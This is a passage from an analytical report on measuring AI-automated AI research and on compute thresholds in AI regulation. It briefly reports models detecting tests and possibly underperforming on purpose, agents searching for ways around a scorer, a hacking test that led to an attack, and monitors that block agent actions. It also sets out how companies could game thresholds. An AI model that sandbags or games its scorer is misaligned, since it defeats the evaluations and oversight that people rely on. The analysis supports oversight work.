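Finally, a developer might test a weaker version of the model than the one it uses, such as an early version or one without the tools its own staff have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A checklist still relies on the developer's word unless someone can check the answers against internal records.

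The model may also perform differently if it detects a test. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5.

### How independent outside testers are

Outside testing addresses several of these problems, but only if the tester is free to report what it finds. METR did its June evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

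Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation used five tasks and was not meant to verify whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policy. Even a genuine outside test can therefore leave the developer to decide whether the threshold applies.

Longer access doesn't remove the problem. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a report published in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary and useful to competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it still decides how much they can see.

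## How reliably can the combined output of many instances be measured, and how can the count be gamed?

A developer can count its running agents at any time from its own server logs. But the count alone is a poor predictor of danger, because most of what agents do is harmless and the exceptions depend heavily on the model and its task.

A limit on the number of instances would treat two fleets from the summer of 2026 much the same, though they were doing different work. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which summarises an Anthropic post of 17 September.

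### What a count of agents can predict

Anthropic also published figures on how often it stopped its agents. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than one billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

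A count becomes more useful when combined with a rate like this:

**expected harmful actions = number of actions × share that are harmful**

If the share of actions that are harmful stays the same, doubling the number of instances doubles the expected number of harmful actions. But that share can change faster than the number of instances can grow. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, started looking for ways around the scorer because their tasks were accidentally impossible. A new set of tasks could make harmful actions a hundred times more common within a day, while running a hundred times as many copies of the same model would take far more hardware. The number of blocked actions is only a rough measure of the number of harmful ones, since a monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones.

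Input limits also go out of date as models improve. A rule that allows 100,000 copies still allows 100,000 when each copy can finish much longer tasks. A token limit becomes looser when a new model needs fewer tokens for the same job, and a compute limit does when each operation produces more useful work. A limit on agent-hours loosens in the same way as a limit on copies, and it also depends on whether the rule counts the time an agent spends waiting for a program to finish.

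Input limits also restrict useful work, such as safety research. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Within the part used for AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of a lab's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. A regulator could exempt safety work from a compute limit, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their work as safety.

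For these reasons, inputs are more useful for deciding when to investigate than for measuring risk. Of the four units, inference compute is the hardest to change by reorganising the same work, and the number of copies is the easiest.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's post also introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index rates work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which it calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

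In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Models can rate far more work than people could read, but a model may misjudge its own contribution in ways that are hard to notice. Work that leaves few written records is also harder to rate. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directs the work, and two reasonable raters could disagree about whether a detailed prompt is still "high-level".

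Even with perfect ratings, AI's share of the work can rise without AI taking over anything people did. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks, all led by people. It then adds 35 minor experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, and lets AI lead them. AI now leads 26% of the work (35 out of 135), although people still lead everything they led before. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because AI changes what work a company does.

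The share of code that AI writes has a similar flaw. One guess, in a post on the same blog, is that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI also lets people generate "lots of very low value code". Extra code can also pile up waiting for human review, which became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

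The 26% figure also doesn't directly measure how much faster research becomes. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, all the work would take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower if much of the work it leads is work that people would have skipped.

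The index is still useful for following one company over time, if Anthropic keeps its method fixed. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to attribute to a few borderline ratings. But a threshold of, say, 50% would mean little without a fixed list of which work to count.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

To test for their threshold of five times the normal trend for three months, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of counting work. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which can keep rising after models master some of the benchmarks, as long as others remain difficult.

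To calculate the rate, they take a company's newest leading model and compare it with an earlier one. If *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date, then:

**rate = (C of new model − C of earlier model) ÷ (t of new model − t of earlier model)**

The model crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the two releases are at least three months apart. Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's system card:

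| Comparison | Scores | Days apart | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.36 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.85 | 3.29 |

The 2.66 is the official result because Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before Mythos Preview. To reach a ratio of five, Mythos Preview would have had to score 175, about 30 points above Opus 4.5 instead of 16.

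The scores are slightly imprecise because the researchers read them from a PDF. If every score were off by one point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be between about 2.1 and 3.4. Mythos Preview's ratio would still be well below five, but it would be unclear whether it exceeded a threshold of three times the trend.

### Equal extra progress

They chose fivefold progress for three months because they wanted a minimum standard that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted. OpenAI's threshold requires five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which they took to mean three. Anthropic's requires twice the baseline pace for a year. In terms of progress beyond the normal trend, the two come to the same amount:

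**extra progress, in years of normal progress = (speed multiple − 1) × duration in years**

Anthropic's threshold requires (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of normal progress, and OpenAI's requires the same amount, (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1. This holds whether capabilities grow by a constant amount or a constant percentage.

The two thresholds are equal only if "several months" means three. If OpenAI meant six, its threshold would require two extra years of progress. They must also share a baseline, which is doubtful because OpenAI uses 2024 alone and earlier versions of Anthropic's threshold used 2018–2024.

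Two companies can each make two years of progress in one year and meet different thresholds. A company that progresses at twice the trend all year meets Anthropic's standard but not OpenAI's. A company that progresses at five times the trend for three months, then at the normal rate for nine, meets both. That supports using OpenAI's version as the minimum, but a regulator relying on it alone would not act against a company that stayed at double speed for years.

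### Measuring progress after the fact

The rate-of-progress threshold can only detect acceleration that has already happened. Mythos Preview's 16-point gain came from work Anthropic did before the finished model was available to help. If Mythos Preview then sped up research, the effect would appear in the scores of later models. The calculation therefore assigns the gain to the newest model, even though any help from AI came mostly from earlier ones.

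Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes their threshold conservative, so companies should have little reason to object to it. Progress should be at least as fast once the new model joins the research. But a conservative threshold triggers late, which is a safety concern because the next generation of models may be well under way by the time a company crosses it.

Anthropic's acceleration clause covers expected progress, so it can give an earlier result, but it also depends more on the company's judgement. Zinner reports that the November determination did not rest on what Anthropic had observed from current models. Outsiders cannot recalculate the company's expectations the way they can recalculate a ratio of benchmark scores.

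### Attributing the speed-up to AI

Faster progress might also come from more chips, more staff or a new idea. The benchmark scores would look the same in each case. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether benchmarks of AI research ability are also rising unusually fast, and whether training or experimental compute has suddenly increased. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

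METR tried to collect such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI and estimated that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

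METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's summary of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain.

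That guess affects the result. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's clause depends partly on the rate expected without AI, so changing the attribution can change whether the company meets it.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. Any threshold that depends on attribution will keep facing this problem, because the best evidence about what makes AI research faster is also valuable to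 competitors.

Staff surveys are a weaker substitute. In interviews and informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

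Researchers also disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets as about 40-fold. The post's own guess is that making employees work about five times faster would be enough, and it calculates that another group's model implies a figure of about eight. The reported 12-fold gain, if accurate, would be more than enough to double progress under the last two estimates but far too small under Anthropic's. The measured 1.9-fold rate doesn't show which estimate is right, because it covers a year in which staff mostly used weaker models.

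Whether the cause of faster progress matters depends on what the threshold is for. Anterola and colleagues answer the attribution problem by arguing that faster progress could call for extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it also increases other risks, such as those from cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is a good reason to slow releases or strengthen security, but a weaker reason to apply safeguards meant specifically for automated research, since a company that sped up by buying more chips may understand its research as well as before.

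### When the result is close to the line

Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it is to apply a twofold threshold. In its public report in August, the company described a considerable speed-up from AI, but one below a factor of two. In a private version, it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

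In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, which does not rule out a twofold one. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

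These conclusions differ less than they seem to. A measurement with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.0, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. With an estimate of 1.9, a developer should act if it must show that it is below the threshold, but can wait if someone else must show that it is above. A rule could avoid this ambiguity by stating which end of the confidence interval to compare with the threshold.

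The interval also understates the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the 1.4 result may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### How a developer could stay below the line

If a limit of 100,000 copies applies to each model, a developer can stay under it by splitting its copies between models, with 60,000 of one and 60,000 of a slightly altered version. It could also divide the work among customer accounts or subsidiaries. Even when nobody is trying to hide anything, the total depends heavily on which systems are counted. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents, for example, covers only one internal platform. A rule would have to add up use across all models and all companies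 under common control. Compute is easier to add than copies because an operation is the same unit for every model.

A developer could also split progress into small steps. If it released a model every two months, no two consecutive releases would be three months apart, so the simplest version of the harmonised threshold would never apply. Anterola and colleagues prevent this by comparing each model with an earlier predecessor, as they did with Mythos Preview. This comparison does not prevent a company from avoiding the threshold if its affiliate trains the strongest model and keeps that model's scores out of the series.

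A company could easily avoid a limit on research agents if it can relabel some of them as product testers. It could also count generating training data as training instead of inference, although the models do the same kind of work under either label. A limit on all use is harder to avoid this way but restricts far more harmless activity. The automation index is especially vulnerable to relabelling, because a company could move work from "leads" to "collaborates" by having someone approve each step without reading it closely.

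Companies may sometimes prefer a high number. Anthropic published its 26% figure while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like evidence that Claude can do research. The direction of any bias therefore depends on whether a high number would help or hurt the company.

A company can make the same gain look slower by delaying a model's release. Suppose a model gains 40 points on a predecessor released 134 days earlier. Its rate is 109 points per year, or 6.7 times the baseline, so it crosses the threshold. If the company holds the model back for another 120 days, the rate falls to 57 points per year, or 3.5 times the baseline. The company's staff could still use the model for research during the delay.

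Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available internally, and suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to avoid the threshold. Zvi notes that including unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress had not accelerated apart from a jump at Mythos. Companies also delay releases for good reasons, including safety, so a delay is not evidence of gaming.

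Shifting the baseline can hide how much progress has sped up. Suppose a company gains 10, 20, 40 and 80 points in four successive years. Progress each year is only twice as fast as in the previous year, but by the fourth year it is eight times as fast as in the first. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a fixed baseline period.

The ratio still depends on the period chosen for the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged. The baseline used for Mythos Preview falls almost entirely after that date. If Anthropic's progress also sped up by 90% then, a baseline from the earlier period would be about 8.6 points per year, and Mythos Preview's ratio would be 5.1, enough to cross the threshold. This is only a rough illustration because Anthropic's scores aren't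 directly comparable to Epoch AI's.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also has to decide when AI's contribution to research became "significant", because the historical baseline covers only progress before then. Choosing a later date could bring faster years into the baseline. At the extreme, if the baseline were the past year's rate, which was 1.9 times the old one, the requirement would rise from 2 to 3.8 times the old rate. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but publishing a cut-off date would prevent it.

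The measures are vulnerable to different tactics:

| Measure | Splitting | Relabelling | Delaying releases | Shifting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies or agent-hours | Vulnerable if limits apply per model or account | Vulnerable, including to a new definition of "agent" | Resistant if internal use counts | Resistant |
| Tokens | Vulnerable if limits apply per model or account | Vulnerable if some uses are exempt | Resistant if internal use counts | Resistant |
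| Inference compute | More resistant, because all models share a unit | Vulnerable if it can pass as training | Resistant if internal use counts | Resistant |
| Share of research led by AI | Vulnerable if the company chooses which work to include | Very vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |
| Rate of progress | Vulnerable if affiliates' models are left out | Resistant | Vulnerable if based on public release dates | Vulnerable |

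The tactics also differ in cost. Relabelling work costs almost nothing, while delaying a release means giving up sales. But a delay may cost little for a company that gains more from using a model in its own research than from selling it. A threshold for automated research matters most for such companies.

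## Do training-compute triggers catch systems that rely on inference?

A training-compute trigger catches a system that relies on inference if its model took a lot of compute to train, or if much of the inference was used to make training data. It can miss a model that took little compute to train but becomes capable by working longer on each task. The number of copies a developer runs, whether one or a million, also has no effect on whether the model meets the trigger.

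The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois all use such triggers, with different rules about what to count.

### What counts as training

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest the presumption, for example with poor benchmark results. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not accept safeguards as grounds for contesting it. The guidelines are not binding, but they describe how the Commission will enforce the Act.

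The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* defines training to include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes). The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for anything that directly updates the weights, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

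Counting the compute used to write practice solutions can decide whether a model crosses the trigger. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model then writes 10 trillion tokens of practice solutions (2 × 10²⁴ operations), and the developer trains it on the best tenth of them (6 × 10²³). The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the trigger. Without the compute for writing the solutions, it would be 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is below. However, the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the developer could honestly report a total this close to the trigger as below it.

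California's Senate Bill 53 has a trigger ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers must count the compute used for initial training and for any later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Reinforcement learning presumably counts as a modification, but it is less clear whether generating training data does.

Illinois' Senate Bill 315 also applies above 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the bill closely follows the definitions and thresholds of both California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Developers therefore face much the same trigger in all three states.

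| Law | Trigger | What counts as training compute | Role of scale or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, private synthetic data | User numbers can support a decision to regulate a model below the trigger |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Initial training, fine-tuning and other modifications | Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
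| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's | Extra duties for large developers |

### Whether the laws measure use

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objected that training compute leaves out how widely people adopt a model. The triggers do leave this out, but the laws do not ignore deployment.

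The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The criteria include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the Act presumes a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission adds in an online FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

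The number of users is a poor proxy for the number of instances. One registered business could run a million agents, while 10,000 others each ask a few questions a day. A developer's own research agents may have no outside users at all. The Act also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Designation is decided model by model, so no number of users triggers it automatically.

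The state laws use revenue to decide who has the heaviest duties. In California, most of these duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists raising this threshold from $100 million among the changes that legislators made to address opposition. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation, but the Commission must update the EU's trigger as technology changes.

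Revenue rises with use if the developer sells access. The million-instance fleet described earlier produces $43 million worth of tokens a day, so selling them would bring in $500 million in 12 days. But the heavier duties would not apply until the next calendar year, and the same fleet would earn nothing directly if it worked on the developer's own research. A company can also exceed $500 million through an unrelated business. Since the heavier duties apply only to developers that have also trained a frontier model, the revenue test can't bring in a company whose models are all below the compute trigger.

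These laws also do not reach every company that runs models on a large scale. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model or starts to. If the owner of Deployment B had rented its million copies from another company, it would not meet that definition. Illinois does require large developers' safety frameworks to address risks from the internal use of their models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Revenue does not capture this important use.

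### The case for an early filter

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute to decide which models to examine, not to judge how dangerous they are. They acknowledge that it is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to increase risk, but each link is imperfect. They therefore want capability tests and risk assessments to determine which safeguards a developer needs.

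The main advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because runs on this scale cost millions of dollars and companies plan them carefully. The Commission relies on these early estimates, so a provider may have to notify it before training ends, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the trigger. By contrast, nobody can count a model's users before release or run capability tests before there is a model to test.

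Training compute is also hard to game, because using less of it with the same methods normally produces a weaker model. A company that rents out chips can check how much compute a developer used without seeing the model or its training data.

Other laws use similar filters. Heim and Koessler mention the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. So a filter can also be based on use, if it is acceptable to wait until people are using the product.

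A training-compute trigger can be a crude early filter if it mostly errs by including harmless models, since later tests can clear them. Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct, because a model below the trigger may never reach those tests. Inference matters mainly because it could make such misses more common.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after pre-training could be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They suggested a margin of about tenfold to allow for future improvements. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% except for one small robotics model. That reason is weaker for reasoning models. In the synthetic-data example above, the later stages add a third to the pre-training total.

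### More inference for each task

Ord's argument is that a model can gain those generations after training. His rule of thumb for trading inference against pre-training, from the version of his essay published by Forethought, can be written as:

**equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference per task)⁰·⁷**

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations gets 10,000 times its normal inference, the formula gives an equivalent training compute of about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The model would perform like one trained with well over California's trigger amount, even though its training used only a tenth of the EU's.

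Extra inference can take little compute if only a few tasks need it. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might have about 100 billion parameters. Giving it 10 million tokens for one hard problem, instead of 1,000, would take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one five-millionth of the EU's trigger.

Adding inference to a model's training total would not solve the problem. A large fleet would soon pass the EU's trigger just by answering trivial questions, while someone could use a model for a few dangerous problems without noticeably changing the total. Ord objects that a threshold based on inference would also require regulating dangerous uses, which is harder than regulating dangerous objects.

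Ord accepts that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help. A model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. But he expects developers to keep raising these limits. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles without reaching a plateau. These are different models, so some of the improvement may have come from training. In the later version of his essay, Ord is more cautious and says only that inference could "potentially undermine" rules based on training compute.

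### Whether the gains run out

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and ban post-training above 10²³. If inference could make up for any shortage of training, these limits would fail too.

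Ruiloba Portilla (2026), a fellow on the team's programme, examined this risk in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an essay that does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. The essay grouped published results on four benchmarks in science, mathematics, general expert knowledge and long documents by the number of tokens the models used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens but eventually levelled off, including in every release period since reasoning models appeared. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

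Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 (10¹·⁴) times as many tokens to reach the same score. This is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate, because 25 to the power of 0.7 is about ten. They disagree about how far a developer can keep replacing training compute with tokens.

The figure of 25 may be too high. It comes from a set of difficult science questions, on which the models with less training needed about 14 times as many tokens as the others to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,000). A model trained with ten times the compute would typically have about three times as many parameters, and so use about three times as many operations per token. The difference in total operations would therefore be only four- to fivefold.

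The plateau is also less certain than it appears from the curves. Each curve compares different models rather than one model using more and more tokens. Every benchmark has a maximum score, so the curve has to flatten as models approach it. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse, that most of the benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts. Repeated attempts can help a lot when tests can identify a correct answer, as Brown and colleagues found with software bugs.

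Two other results from 2026 fit the idea that the gains from extra inference depend on the task. In METR's contest to train a language model faster, AI models stopped being better value than human experts after a few thousand dollars at most. Sumner used far more computing productively in the Bun port, where the work was easy to split and check. Neither result shows what extra inference could do for a model known to be below a legal trigger.

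OpenAI's two open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, come closer to such a test. Ruiloba Portilla uses estimates that training them took 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts both below the EU's presumption threshold. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark and tended to gain more from extra tokens on the harder ones. On scientific programming, its score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens, but on another benchmark the smaller model gained more.

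If that pattern holds, extra inference is a weaker substitute for training when tasks are long and difficult, and those tasks matter most for autonomy. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, each tested at two levels of effort, and neither model received anything like the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's example.

Regulators could allow for inference by lowering the trigger. With Ord's rule, the trigger would have to be:

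**trigger = training compute of concern ÷ (largest useful increase in inference)⁰·⁷**

Suppose a government is concerned about models that perform as if they had taken 10²⁶ operations to train. If up to 100 times more inference is useful, the trigger should be about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If up to 10,000 times more is useful, it should be about 1.6 × 10²³. The lower trigger would cover even a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which the Commission estimates took 3.7 × 10²³ operations to train. The Commission usually treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the lower trigger would cover most general-purpose models.

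As a narrower alternative, Ord suggests keeping the higher trigger for most models and using a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models that have had the post-training needed to benefit from a lot of inference. He admits this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines. Regulators would have to decide how much reasoning ability qualifies a model for the lower trigger, but they could do so before release. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare their largest reasoning budget, which would help regulators test the model at the right level.

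### Inference that becomes training data

Developers also use inference to make better training data, and how that compute is counted matters much more here. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go, relied heavily on this method. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look further ahead. The network plus search played better than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the choices the two made together, then repeated the process with the improved network.

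After 40 days and 29 million games, the network was rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, because much of the improvement from inference had become part of the network.

Ord suggests that language models might improve in the same way. One model would reason at length, and a new model would learn to give the same answers with less reasoning. This may not work as well as it did in Go, where the rules determine who has won. Ruiloba Portilla finds indirect signs that the method is becoming more practical, but no direct evidence that companies are using it. The cost of running one collection of benchmarks at a given score fell about 73-fold a year. A weighted estimate is 27-fold when it excludes an early, very expensive reasoning model that distorts the trend. Emberson and Roodman's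 estimate, on other benchmarks, was 13-fold. At any of these rates, synthetic data would become much cheaper within a year or two.

The EU's rules already cover much of this process, because a provider has to count the operations used to generate private data. If each new model starts from the previous one's weights, as in AlphaGo Zero, the operations used to train those weights also count.

But the total can start again if the developer trains a separate model. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model when a new model learns from it, a process called distillation. Suppose training the parent took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, generating private synthetic data took 10²⁴ and training the new model took 3 × 10²⁴. The whole process took 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the developer has to count only 4 × 10²⁴ for the new model. If it publishes the synthetic data, it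 can also leave out the compute used to generate it. The Commission allows this because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

Regulators could reduce this gap by requiring developers to count the compute for their own parent models, or at least to report which models they used. But counting all of that compute would have odd results, because a tiny model for summarising emails could be assigned the whole total of the powerful model used to train it.

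Ord also worries that a company could repeat this process internally without outsiders knowing, since the EU requires oversight only once a company deploys a model. The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem for models a company plans to sell, because their legal lifecycle begins at the start of the main pre-training run. The guidelines do not solve it for models a company intends to keep for its own use.

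### Other ways to stay below a trigger

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), identify four techniques that can save training compute without making a model less capable. Developers can fine-tune a model, reuse an existing model to train another, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or use more inference. The EU's accounting covers some of these better than others:

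| Technique | What the EU's rules count | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The original provider's later training | Most changes by other companies |
| Reusing a model | Private data it generates, and any weights that a new model takes from it | The parent's own training, in distillation |
| Expanding a model | The training behind the original weights | Little, if the developer keeps good records |
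| More inference | Inference that produces private training data | Inference when people use the model |

Fine-tuning by other companies may be a large gap in training-compute triggers. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, that means more than 3 × 10²⁴. Yet the improvements that Heim and Koessler compared to a five- to twentyfold increase in training often took very little compute. Lowering the limit would bring in thousands of companies that make harmless changes, so it would be more useful to test whether a change made the model much more capable.

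### More copies of the same model

Training compute, however it is counted, does not show how many copies of a model are running. If the owner of Deployment B went from one instance to a million, the model's training compute would stay the same. This problem differs from the one Ord describes, in which each task gets more inference. It affects models above and below a trigger, and it would remain even if extra reasoning never improved an answer.

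Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ greatly in how many copies a developer can run. If a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training tokens, training compute stays the same. Each copy then needs half as many operations per token, so the same chips can run about twice as many copies at the same speed. Developers are already moving toward smaller models trained on more data because small models are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of training compute.

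Once a model exceeds a compute trigger, regulators can still address the number of copies through the duties that then apply to its provider. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing risks while the model is in use, and the Commission expects them to consider autonomous abilities and use by agents. That assessment could include how many instances are running, even though the trigger doesn't count them. For a model below the trigger, the state laws give regulators no similar way to address the number of copies, and the Commission would first have to find out how widely the model was being used.

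## How could a regulator observe total AI activity?

A regulator can estimate from outside how many copies of a model a company's hardware could run. To learn how many the company does run, and for whom, the regulator needs records that only the company or its cloud provider holds. Sources of information range from the chips to the work done on them, and those closer to actual use depend more on the company's cooperation.

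| Source | What a regulator sees | What it has to infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
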